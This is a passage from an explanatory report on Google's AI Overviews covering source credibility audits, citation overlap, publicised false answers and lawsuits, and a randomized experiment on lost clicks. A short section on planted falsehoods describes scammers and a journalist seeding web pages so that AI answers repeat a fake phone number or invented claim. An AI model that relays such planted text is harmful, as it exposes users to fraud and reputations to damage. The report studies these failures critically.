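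Xu and colleagues used a score that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The first pages of results in Xu and colleagues' data had about 32 links each, compared with about nine ordinary results in Grossman and colleagues' data. Half of the links went to social media and similar platforms, and many of these probably came from the rows of videos and posts that Google places among the ordinary results.

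The AI Overviews' advantage disappears at the top of the page, where people pay most attention. The first link averaged 0.777, against 0.740 for the AI Overview's sources on the same searches. The first three links were also slightly ahead, and AI Overviews led only when Xu and colleagues counted ten or more links.

The rating scale explains less of the dispute. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and merged its medium and low credibility tiers into one "low" group. When Xu and colleagues applied that website's ratings for factual reporting to their own sample, AI Overviews still scored higher than the full first page. Which sites have a rating at all matters more. When Xu and colleagues kept only domains that another set of news ratings also covered, the first-page average rose to 0.827 and AI Overviews led by 0.008. This restriction presumably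 removed social platforms. If so, most of the original gap arose because AI Overviews cite fewer social media posts, and little of it because they choose better news sites.

| Study | Queries | Ratings and coverage | Compared with | Result for AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 older queries, 2024 and 2025, up to 243 countries | Credibility tiers, for about a fifth of domains | Ordinary first-page results | Fewer high-credibility sources |
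| Xu and colleagues | Trending US queries, spring 2026 | Numerical score, for 60% of citations and 49% of first-page links | All first-page links | More credible (0.732 against 0.611) |
| Xu and colleagues | The same | The same score | First three links | Slightly less credible (0.736 against 0.753) |
| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about US politicians, December 2025 | Credibility tiers, for about half of sources | Ordinary first-page results | Slightly more questionable sources (11.4% against 10.6%) |
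| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Six criteria for individual pages | First five results | Slightly worse on four criteria, no different on two |

A serious weakness of Aral and colleagues' comparison is that only a fifth of domains have ratings, so a typical page's score depends on about two results. Their finding that AI Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones relies on the same ratings. Still, the results for politicians and health are in the same direction as theirs. The sources in AI Overviews appear to be about as credible as the few links that people usually look at, or slightly less so.

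To settle the matter, researchers could take a sample of real searches and collect the AI Overview and the ordinary results at the same moment. People who don't know where each page came from would then rate each page individually, because a website's general reputation is a weak guide to one page about one drug. They would need to rate pages from shops, hospitals and forums as well as news sites. The researchers would weight each link by how often people see or click it, so that a post at the bottom of the page counts less than the first result.

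### Different pages for the same search

On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in an AI Overview appeared nowhere on the first page of the same search, and 52% were missing from the first ten links. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same figure in September 2025, with 53% of domains outside the first ten results and 27% outside the first hundred. In Xu and colleagues' data, the cited sources missing from the first page had slightly higher credibility scores than those that appeared there, and 3.4% of the missing sources came from social media and similar platforms, compared with 18.5% of those on the first page.

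Grossman and colleagues, who presented their work at SIGIR 2026, a conference on information retrieval, compared individual pages instead of whole domains. For 7,439 queries, they collected the sources from Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot model with access to Google Search. They measured the overlap between two lists of pages, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard similarity:

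*J*(*A*, *B*) = (pages in both lists) / (different pages in the two lists combined).

Overlap scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. AI Overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18. Since each list had about nine pages, a typical pair shared fewer than three. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped even less, at 0.11, although Google runs both. Low overlap alone doesn't show a loss of quality. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results had less in common with Bing's than with its own AI Overviews.

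Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews and ordinary results shared 68% of their 100 most-cited domains, but they added up citations across 11,000 queries before comparing. Their result is consistent with the previous finding because the same large websites dominate both overall, even though the two products tend to bring up different pages for any single search.

The share of Grossman and colleagues' queries that returned YouTube, which Google owns, was 17 percentage points higher for AI Overviews than for ordinary results. Reddit's share was 28 points lower and Wikipedia's was 12 points lower. For questions about politicians, the share for the official site of the US Congress was 47 points lower, while the shares for the *New York Times*, Politico and AP News were all higher.

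Websites can also use a control called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and its cited sources. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that had used the control. Google says it doesn't affect AI Overviews, but they also cited such sites less often than ordinary search did. This gap remained after Grossman and colleagues allowed for a site's popularity and subject, though the sites may differ in some other way that explains it.

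The studies disagree about whether AI Overviews link to popular websites more often than ordinary results do. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often to the thousand most popular sites and less often to the rest. Grossman and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction: 36.5% of AI Overview sources came from the top thousand, compared with 37.8% of ordinary results. For the source listed first, the shares were 40.0% and 52.7%. Kirsten and colleagues also found fewer very popular sites in AI Overviews. In Xu and colleagues' data, five websites received 20% of all citations but 47% of first-page links. The teams used different queries and popularity rankings, but on balance AI Overviews seem to spread citations somewhat more widely than ordinary results do.

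### Variety within an answer and between answers

An answer can cite many websites and still present one point of view. Aral and colleagues turned each sentence or bullet point in an AI Overview, and each text extract on the ordinary results page, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their measure of variety is the average of

1 − cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

over all pairs of vectors *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ in the answer or on the page. It is close to 0 when every piece means nearly the same thing. AI Overviews had less variety than ordinary results in every subject, even after a model had paraphrased both to remove differences in style. That may partly reflect the task, since sentences in one coherent answer naturally stay closer together than extracts from separate websites. Kirsten and colleagues found that generative search systems often covered about as many topics as ordinary search.

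Grossman and colleagues have more direct evidence on contested questions. They searched for 1,000 debate topics, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Of the AI Overviews that appeared, 33.4% began with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses. Some of these Overviews then gave the other side, but a reader who doesn't click "Show more" may see only the opening. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 1.0% of the words in AI Overviews, compared with 2.5% in answers from an OpenAI model without web search. Different companies built these two systems, so the difference can't be attributed to search alone.

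The same search can also return different answers. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same location and type of device, the two sets of AI Overview sources had a Jaccard similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for ordinary results. Changing "what is" to "what's", or adding a question mark, reduced the overlap further. Answers with less similar sources also had less similar wording.

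Over longer periods, the answers change much more. Many of Xu and colleagues' queries trended on several days, and when a query produced an AI Overview on two successive occasions, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. The sources had an average similarity of 0.157. Some of this change is desirable because trending news changes quickly. But Kirsten and colleagues used mostly longer-lasting questions, and after two months only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% for ordinary results. An auditor therefore has to repeat each search many times to estimate how often the same error appears.

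## False answers that reached the public

Most public criticism of AI Overviews has been prompted by individual wrong answers that someone saved and shared, rather than by the error rates found in audits. The best-documented cases have different causes, so a change that prevents one kind of error may not prevent another. Nearly all of these cases predate Google's redesign of May 2026.

### Glue and rocks

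Within days of the American launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One answer suggested keeping cheese from sliding off a pizza by mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce", according to Fortune (2024). Another recommended eating rocks for their minerals.

Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from about two weeks after the launch, gives the company's explanation for the false answers. Hardly anyone had searched for "how many rocks should I eat", and few web pages treated the question seriously. One of the few that addressed it at all was a satirical article, which a maker of geological software had republished on its website. The AI Overview accurately repeated what the article said and linked to it. The answer about glue came from a joke on a discussion forum.

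Both answers came from poor sources. Someone who followed ordinary links to the same pages might have noticed the tone of the forum or the silliness of the full article, but a short, neutrally worded summary removes those clues.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries so that they would not trigger an AI Overview, and it limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead users. It also tightened the conditions for answering health searches.

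9to5Google reported that AI Overviews repeated the advice to put glue on pizza after Google had stopped showing them for the queries that led to the first mistake. The query "how much glue to add to pizza" still produced an overview, which drew on news articles about the original error. Those articles were accurate and treated the advice as a blunder, but the system misread them. Google then seems to have blocked that query too.

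### Health answers

The examples in The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) are more serious. One AI Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to stay away from fatty food. Specialists normally recommend the reverse, and they warned that patients who followed the AI answer could be more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Many people with the disease struggle to keep their weight up and need the calories to withstand treatment. Low-fat diets are common advice after pancreatitis, an inflammation of the same organ, so the system may have applied a page about pancreatitis to pancreatic cancer, but that is only a guess.

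Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk* describes a search for the normal range for liver tests. The answer gave masses of numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could have compared their own result with those numbers and concluded that they were healthy. Each number may well have been right for some group of patients, but the answer failed because it didn't say which group.

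Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). But it withdrew the AI Overviews for two phrasings of the liver question. Gizmodo tried both and got short extracts from ordinary results instead. Android Authority noted that Google had removed the overviews only for specific phrases, so a patient who worded the question differently could presumably still get one.

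A featured snippet, Google's extract from a single website, can leave out the same context. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, searched from a New York address in April 2025. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions. Both formats appeared for 322 questions, and the two texts were inconsistent in 32.3% of these pairs.

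Only 1.8% of the pairs, about six, gave opposite answers. In another 18.7%, the two texts gave numbers or time ranges that didn't match, and 11.8% differed in some other way, such as how serious they made a risk sound. One inconsistency was about eating feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

Google said in 2024, and again in its reply to the Guardian, that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets. Hu and colleagues didn't check which text was medically correct, but their figures help to test this claim. When two texts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the two formats' error rates must add up to at least the rate of contradiction. If the formats are equally accurate on these questions and every inconsistency is a real contradiction, each must be wrong at least about 16% of the time, which is half the 32.3%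 inconsistency rate. If only the flat contradictions count, the minimum falls to 0.9%. Doctors would have to review the mismatched numbers to narrow that range. Google's comparison offers little reassurance because the company hasn't published how accurate featured snippets are.

Only about 11% of the AI Overviews and 7% of the snippets suggested consulting a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice, and a question about when babies start to smile probably doesn't. Google says AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. But Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accuses the company of playing down warnings that its medical advice may be wrong.

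Some of the audit's results were favourable to AI Overviews. Asking whether something was "safe" rather than "unsafe" made no statistically significant difference to the tone of the answer. Shops and social media made up 17% of the AI Overviews' sources and 35% of the ordinary links, counting only the most frequently cited websites.

Problems with sources have continued since the redesign. In *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, Mendès France (2026) tested health searches in France three months after AI Overviews arrived there. In one test, all 24 AI Overviews recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne without a warning about its author. Perronne defends a diagnosis of chronic Lyme disease that 24 medical societies reject, and the Paris public hospitals removed him as a head of department in 2020 over other remarks. A bookshop would also list the book without a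 warning, but not normally as an answer to a health question.

### Planted falsehoods

A system that searches the open web can also pick up text written to deceive people. In 2025, an American traveller, Alex Rivlin, searched Google for the customer service number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean, and the AI Overview highlighted a number that belonged to scammers. According to BABL AI's *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud*, the person who answered knew convincing details about shuttle services and fees, and Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. He later noticed bogus charges. Notebookcheck adds that the card company blocked them, so he lost no money.

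The same number also appeared online as the contact for other cruise companies. Scammers plant such numbers on many websites, which makes the deception harder to detect because several pages list the same number. Google told The Washington Post that it had acted on several of the examples and was working on improvements for "rarer queries like these". However, a search for a large cruise line's phone number does not seem especially rare, and Royal Caribbean publishes the real number on its website.

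This kind of fraud existed before AI-generated answers. Staff at a fraud helpline run by AARP, an American organisation for older people, call customer service scams "an everyday occurrence" and have heard from victims who clicked on illegitimate links in ordinary search results. Rivlin might have found the same number without an AI Overview. An AI Overview could make the fraud more effective by presenting a single number as the answer, but a good filter could also make it less common there than among ordinary links. One victim's story isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

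Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, as a test, got ChatGPT and AI Overviews to repeat a false claim about his talent for eating hot dogs. He had invented the claim, so there is no doubt about where it came from.

### Lawsuits over false answers

Some people and companies have sued Google over statements about them in AI Overviews. In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing an AI Overview that falsely described him as a sex offender. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly, according to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026). MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million but ended the case on July 29, 2026, as 105.9 The Region (2026) reported, so no court ruled on his claim.

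Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. It alleges that former customers blamed Google search results, where they had read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. According to PPC Land, the state had never sued the company. Wolf River has claimed more than $24 million in damages. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026).

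In a German case from January 2026, a search for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a false AI Overview. The answer began with "yes", followed by claims that the business lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The publisher and a related company complained on February 2, but a similar answer appeared on February 10.

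On May 28, the regional court LG München I (2026) found that the AI Overview had connected the two publishers with other companies, although none of the linked pages made that connection. The source listed first, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers. Google pointed to negative customer reviews of the publishers, but those don't explain the invented connection.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court replied that the text was complete on its own and gave readers no reason to check it. It added that the feature would lose much of its benefit if people had to open every link. The court treated the AI answer as Google's own statement and issued an interim injunction against most of the claims. The basis for holding Google liable was unusual, although the falsehood itself was ordinary, as Vetrugno (2026) observes in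 *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause | Example | Better retrieval | A better model | Withholding the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor source | Eating rocks | Helps only if a serious page exists | Helps if the model recognises satire | Works well, since few people need an answer |
| Misread source | The Munich publishers | Helps by leaving out pages about other companies | Helps most, especially with a check against the sources | Works, but also removes accurate warnings about real scams |
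| Missing context | Liver test ranges | Helps if it finds ranges for different patients | Helps if the model says whom a range applies to | Works for the blocked phrases, though an extract may have the same gap |
| Deliberate planting | The cruise line's phone number | Helps most, by taking the number from the company's own site | Helps little when the false text looks genuine | Works if the ordinary links are safer |

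The Munich court suggested that Google could at least compare its text with the source pages. This is technically feasible, since Xu and colleagues automated a similar comparison for their audit. Such a check would probably have caught the false connection between the publishers and other companies, but it would not have stopped the advice about rocks, because the cited page contained that advice. The same is probably true of the scam number.

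Withholding an answer depends on recognising a risky query or answer in time. Google already withholds some answers after generating them. Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews that were present in the code of results pages but hidden from users. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. The filter apparently removes some of the worst answers, but the liver and glue cases show that blocking particular phrases after a complaint is a weak safeguard.

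### What incidents can prove

An authentic screenshot proves that a particular failure is possible. Expert comment on it can also indicate how severe the consequences might be, as with the advice on pancreatic cancer. How many times people were shown the error is a separate matter. Suppose that people search for something *N* times in a month, that the trigger rate is *t*, and that a share *e* of the resulting AI Overviews contains the error. People then see the error

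*N* × *t* × *e*

times. A screenshot shows only that this number is at least one. For the question about rocks, *N* was close to zero until the screenshots spread. For the normal range of a liver test it is probably large, but Google has the figures and outsiders don't.

Reporters also look for failures and publish the worst ones, so their examples are a poor basis for estimating *e*. Five dangerous answers would suggest a much rarer problem if they came from 20,000 searches rather than 20. Some screenshots are also fake. Google said in 2024 that AI Overviews about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had never appeared. Repeating a search doesn't settle whether a screenshot is real, because the summary can change. The Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity, got different summaries drawn from different sources when it repeated a search.

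Google has answered most of these reports by saying that the failures are rare or the examples unrepresentative. That is convincing for the answer about eating rocks. But Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* argued at the time that other failures came from ordinary searches, such as how to get cheese to stick to pizza, which the older search engine had handled without trouble. Rare queries can also together make up a large share of all searches, even if few people make each one.

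Google's most precise figure in 2024 was that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had led to a content policy violation. This is much narrower than an error rate because it covers only violations that Google found, such as harmful or obscene content, and a wrong test range might not count as one. It also counts each unique query once, so a question that 100,000 people typed has the same weight as one that a single person typed.

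To answer the objection properly, Google would need to have outside experts judge the answers to a random sample of real searches, then publish the error rates, with separate figures for subjects such as health. The share of unsupported claims, which Xu and colleagues measured, can't replace these rates because an unsupported claim may be true. For each reported incident, Google could also disclose how many times the answer appeared, for which search wordings and for how long. A holdback experiment could estimate what the same people would have seen without the AI answer. Google could supply everything except the experts' judgments from its own systems.

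Even those figures would not show who believed the answer and acted on it. The concert organisers and Rivlin did, and Wolf River says its customers did too. All three cases became known because someone could connect a loss, or an attempted fraud, to a particular search. A patient who eats too little fat after reading an AI Overview may never make that connection, and their doctor may not either. Lawsuits and press reports are therefore likely to miss more of the harm to health than of the harm to reputations.

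None of these investigations, audits or lawsuits identifies a person physically injured because of a generated answer in search. That is weak evidence that nobody has been. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from AI guidance leaves no record outside the platform, and that users have no way to report it. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined other health charities in an open letter asking the British government for proper monitoring of how AI-generated information affects patient safety. The letter had 115 signatories, according to Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*.

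## An experiment that removed AI Overviews for two weeks

Google could measure how AI Overviews affect clicks by hiding them from a random group of users. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business told Seufert in the podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that Google must have done this internally, but outside researchers have no access to such tests. Agarwal and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University therefore ran a smaller test, using a browser extension that removed AI Overviews before people saw them. They collected their data in January and February 2026, so the results describe AI Overviews before the May redesign.

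### How the extension changed the page

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans on Prolific who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their browser extension checked each person's previous 20 days of desktop browsing and rejected anyone with fewer than 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites or 10 active days. This kept out people who used their computer mainly for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 took part. Agarwal and Sen also removed 19 people who rate search results for Google as paid work, because they don't search like ordinary users.

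The extension assigned people to groups at random as they joined. For 396 people (the normal group), Google worked as usual. For 374 people, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the rest of the page up. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode for every search. Everyone who kept the extension for two weeks received a bonus.

Hardly anyone in the group without AI Overviews realised what had changed. In a survey at the end, more than 95% of both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Pages took 2.02 seconds to load for the group without AI Overviews and 1.97 seconds for the normal group. This matters because people who knew that the AI Overviews were missing might have clicked more links out of curiosity or to help the researchers.

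Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered their plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* the day before recruitment began. The plan named clicks as a primary outcome and listed several ways they would divide up the results. Registration makes it harder to pick a flattering outcome once the data are in. They planned for about 1,500 people and got fewer, but they had calculated that about 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

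### Clicks on affected searches

Google still generated AI Overviews for people who couldn't see them, and the extension recorded each one it removed. So Agarwal and Sen could compare searches where Google showed the normal group an AI Overview with searches where the other group would have seen one. Below, "affected searches" refers to both kinds.

AI Overviews reduced organic clicks on affected searches by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%, according to the revised results in Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. The averages in the next table come from the April draft, where the two estimates were 38% and 33%.

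| Searches | Measure | Normal group | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Affected | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| All others | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All others | Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| All searches | Organic clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| All searches | Zero-click searches | 60% | 50% |

Searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview serve as a check, because the extension had nothing to remove and both groups saw the same thing. If the group without AI Overviews had happened to include people who click more, or if the extension had changed people's behaviour in some other way, the groups' clicks should have differed on these searches too. The two groups averaged 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

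After the two weeks, the extension swapped the groups, which provided a second check. About 60% of participants had kept it installed, Sen told Seufert. People who now saw AI Overviews clicked less than before, and people who had lost them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. A lasting difference between the two groups can't explain this reversal.

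Most zero-click searches would have ended without a click anyway. Out of 100 affected searches, 72 ended without a click when the AI Overview was shown and 54 when it was removed, so the AI Overview accounts for about 18 of the 72. Counting every zero-click search as a visit that Google took from a website would overstate the loss fourfold.

AI Overviews mainly reduced the share of searches that led to any click. In the normal group, 28% of affected searches led to at least one click, compared with 46% in the group without AI Overviews. Searches with at least one click averaged a similar number of clicks in both groups, about 1.4 (0.38 / 0.28) in the normal group and about 1.3 in the group without AI Overviews.

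### From affected searches to all searches

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which made up about 42% of the total. Using the April shares for each group, the average over all searches is

normal group: 0.43 × 0.38 + 0.57 × 0.63 = 0.52

AI Overviews hidden: 0.41 × 0.61 + 0.59 × 0.66 = 0.64.

So people in the normal group made about 19% fewer organic clicks per search overall.

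Even that is probably a little high, because it includes the small difference on searches where the extension changed nothing. Counting only the affected searches, the loss is about 0.42 × 0.24 = 0.10 clicks per search, or 16% of 0.64. (Agarwal and Sen report the gap between 0.38 and 0.61 as 0.24 because of rounding.)

The April draft also gives totals per person for the 713 people in these two groups who stayed active for the full two weeks. Those in the normal group made about 51 organic clicks each, 15% fewer than the roughly 60 made by those without AI Overviews. This comparison is useful because it includes any change in how often people searched. Depending on the method, AI Overviews reduced these people's clicks from Google to outside websites by 15% to 19%.

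### Where the loss was largest

Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with an AI Overview at the top of the page. Removing it from there raised organic clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search in the April draft, while removing one from further down barely changed them (0.68 to 0.69). But Google chose each position, and it may place AI Overviews lower when people already know which website they want. The high click rate on those searches, even with an AI Overview present, fits that explanation. An experiment would have to randomize the position of AI Overviews to show whether moving them down the page would save clicks.

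When the extension removed an AI Overview from the top of the page, the first ordinary result gained the most, rising from 0.12 to 0.23 clicks per search. People may skip this link because the AI Overview has answered their question, or because it has pushed the link out of sight. Deleting the AI Overview removes both causes at once, so the experiment can't separate them. If position matters most, a shorter answer, or one that opens only on request, might preserve many of the clicks while still helping people who want an AI answer. Agarwal suggested both designs to Seufert and said he didn't expect Google to adopt them without regulation.

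Removing an AI Overview also doesn't recreate the page Google would have built if the feature had never existed, which might have had a featured snippet in the same place. Chapekis and colleagues cite earlier research in which such features also reduced clicks, so the loss of clicks compared with the older kind of results page could be smaller than 39.8%.

The effect was concentrated in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. AI Overviews appeared for 53% of these, compared with 15% of searches for a particular website and 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something, according to Search Engine Journal. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on the last two kinds, but their data included few such searches with an AI Overview.

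AI Overviews reduced clicks more among older participants. Hiding them added about 0.18 clicks per affected search for people up to the median age of 37 and about 0.32 for people above it. The effect was also larger for people comfortable using AI tools, while gender and race made no detectable difference. The evidence for the age difference is only moderately strong, because Agarwal and Sen tested five characteristics, which gives a 23% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. It is also weak evidence about old age, since the average participant was 38 or 39.

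Clicks on advertisements averaged 0.02 per affected search in both groups. This appears to conflict with what Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, told the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Search Engine Roundtable's summary, *Watch Google's Liz Reid Interviewed By WSJ On AI Search* (2025), she said that ad clicks had fallen on pages with AI Overviews but that extra queries made up for the loss. However, there were only about two ad clicks per 100 searches, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall.

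The links inside AI Overviews replaced few of the lost visits. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that these links get about 8% of all clicks. If they mean clicks on searches with an AI Overview, that is about 3 clicks per 100 such searches. The normal group's 0.38 clicks already include these, so ordinary links lost slightly more clicks than the headline figure. The small share also limits what publishers could gain from rules that let them opt out of AI Overviews or charge for each citation, because neither would bring back people who read the AI answer and don't click through.

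### Why Pew's comparison isn't a causal estimate

The best-known earlier figures come from Pew Research Center, which followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI Overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 16% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 26% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

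A fall from 15% to 8% is a drop of nearly half, close to what Agarwal and Sen found. But in Pew's data, Google decided which searches got an AI Overview. It showed one for 53% of searches with ten words or more and 8% of those with one or two, so part of the gap in clicks could come from differences between the searches.

The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues, the Pew researchers who analysed the data further, adjusted for the query's length, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. For plain keyword searches, the odds of a click were about half as high when an AI Overview was present, and the gap narrowed as queries got longer.

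These adjustments account for how people worded a search, which is a rough guide to what they wanted. "Chase bank login" and "chase bank founder" both have three words and no question word, but the first searcher needs a website and the second needs a name. Chapekis and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions from their data.

In the later experiment, this kind of comparison would have come close to the actual effect. In the normal group, affected searches had 0.38 clicks and other searches 0.63, a gap of 40% that could have been calculated without a randomized experiment. The actual effect in the same draft was 38%. The two figures are close because, with AI Overviews removed, affected searches produced almost as many clicks as the others, 0.61 against 0.66. This makes Pew's result more believable but doesn't validate it, because AI Overviews appeared for only 18% of searches in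 Pew's data, and those searches may have differed more from the rest.

The two studies differ much more in how often people clicked at all. In the experiment, about half of the searches without an AI Overview led to an organic click, compared with 15% of visits in Pew's study. Much of this difference probably comes from how Pew identified clicks. Pew counted a click only when the next page a person visited matched a link on the results page, which it reconstructed by running the search again in April. If a link had disappeared by then, Pew would have counted a click on it as leaving Google for another site. Pew's 68,879 searches also produced 91,121 visits to results pages. Someone who returned to the results and then closed the browser would have added a visit without a click.

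Google rejected Pew's study, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported. The claim about the queries is hard to assess because outsiders can't compare them with Google's full traffic. Pew recruited its panel by sampling home addresses, which usually gives a more representative group than recruiting through Prolific. A stronger objection is that Pew's study lacked random assignment, a problem that Agarwal and Sen's randomized experiment largely addresses.

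### Why the AI Mode results are only suggestive

In the April draft, people whom the extension sent to AI Mode made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the normal group, and 70% of their searches ended without a click. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, including any follow-up questions. This tends to raise the number of clicks per search, so the gap could be larger if each question were counted separately.

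However, many people left this group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google to show plain web results. The people who remained may have differed from the normal group, even though assignment was random.

Dropout alone could produce a gap in clicks. Suppose that half of a group of 200 people average 0.6 clicks per search and the other half 0.3, for an overall average of 0.45, and that AI Mode doesn't change anyone's clicking. If 60 of the 100 frequent clickers leave because they dislike AI Mode, the average among the remaining 140 people falls to about 0.39. A researcher comparing them with a complete group would see a 14% fall that AI Mode didn't cause. In the real experiment, people who like visiting websites had the most reason to leave, so the true effect on clicks could be smaller than the reported one.

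Dropout probably biases the satisfaction ratings in the other direction. On a five-point scale, people who stayed in AI Mode rated their overall satisfaction with Google 1.14 points lower than the normal group did, and the quality of information 1.15 points lower, according to PPC Land. People who hated AI Mode had often dropped out before the survey, so the average rating from everyone assigned to it would probably have been lower still.

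These ratings come from people who had to use AI Mode even to find a login page. They are weak evidence about the roughly one billion people who now use it each month, many of them by choice. They are more relevant to a version of Google in which every search leads to a conversation, although the May 2026 redesign does not go that far.

### Google's claim that people search more

Google defends AI Overviews with three main arguments: people search more, websites get better clicks, and users prefer the new results. *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) sets out all three.

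Reid believes AI makes searching easy enough that people look up questions they would otherwise drop because finding the answer would take too long, PPC Land reports. Reid adds that pages with AI Overviews show more links. More searches and more links could then bring websites as many visits as before, even if each search is less likely to produce one.

On an earnings call in July 2026, Pichai said that AI Overviews and AI Mode were both increasing the number of queries. In October, he credited AI investments with a five-year high in query growth, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). He didn't give the growth rate, and Google didn't say how much of the growth came from AI features (Abu-Fadel, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*, 2026).

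Growth in total queries can't show what caused it. Pichai said on the July call that Search use reached a record during the 2026 World Cup, and football explains at least some of that. At Google's developer conference in May, he said that people who use AI features in Search use Search more. But people who search often see more AI Overviews, so this would be true even if the feature didn't change anyone's habits.

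Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in how often people searched. The normal group averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and people without AI Overviews made about 5 fewer. The standard error was 8.57, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 fewer searches to about 12 more. If AI Overviews led people to make 10% more of the searches that trigger them, each person would make only about 4 extra searches over the two weeks, and the experiment was far too small to confirm or rule out a change of that size.

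Even the difference of 5 searches may not have been caused by removing AI Overviews. In the 20 days before the experiment, the group that later lost them was already visiting Google about 10% less often than the normal group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Google could be right that queries have grown, and websites could still receive fewer clicks overall. If each affected search produces 39.8% fewer clicks, the number of such searches must grow by 66% to restore the original total (1 / 0.602 = 1.66). If the number grew by 10%, for example, websites would still receive about 34% fewer clicks from these searches. Google's statements don't suggest growth close to 66%.

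The experiment may still overstate the loss, for a reason related to Reid's argument. By January 2026, people had used AI Overviews for more than a year and a half, and some had presumably learned to type questions they would once have dropped. They probably kept asking such questions while AI Overviews were hidden, because two weeks is too short for the habit to fade. If so, some of that group's clicks came from searches that would never have happened if AI Overviews had not existed, and websites did not lose those visits to AI Overviews.

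A holdback experiment lasting a year or more would give a better answer. A suitable outcome to measure would be whether people come back to Search more often, which Reid describes as a key signal for Google in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. She considers this a higher bar than making more searches once they are there. Agarwal and Sen's extension couldn't record searches on phones, so it would have missed part of any change in how often people return.

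### Google's claims about clicks

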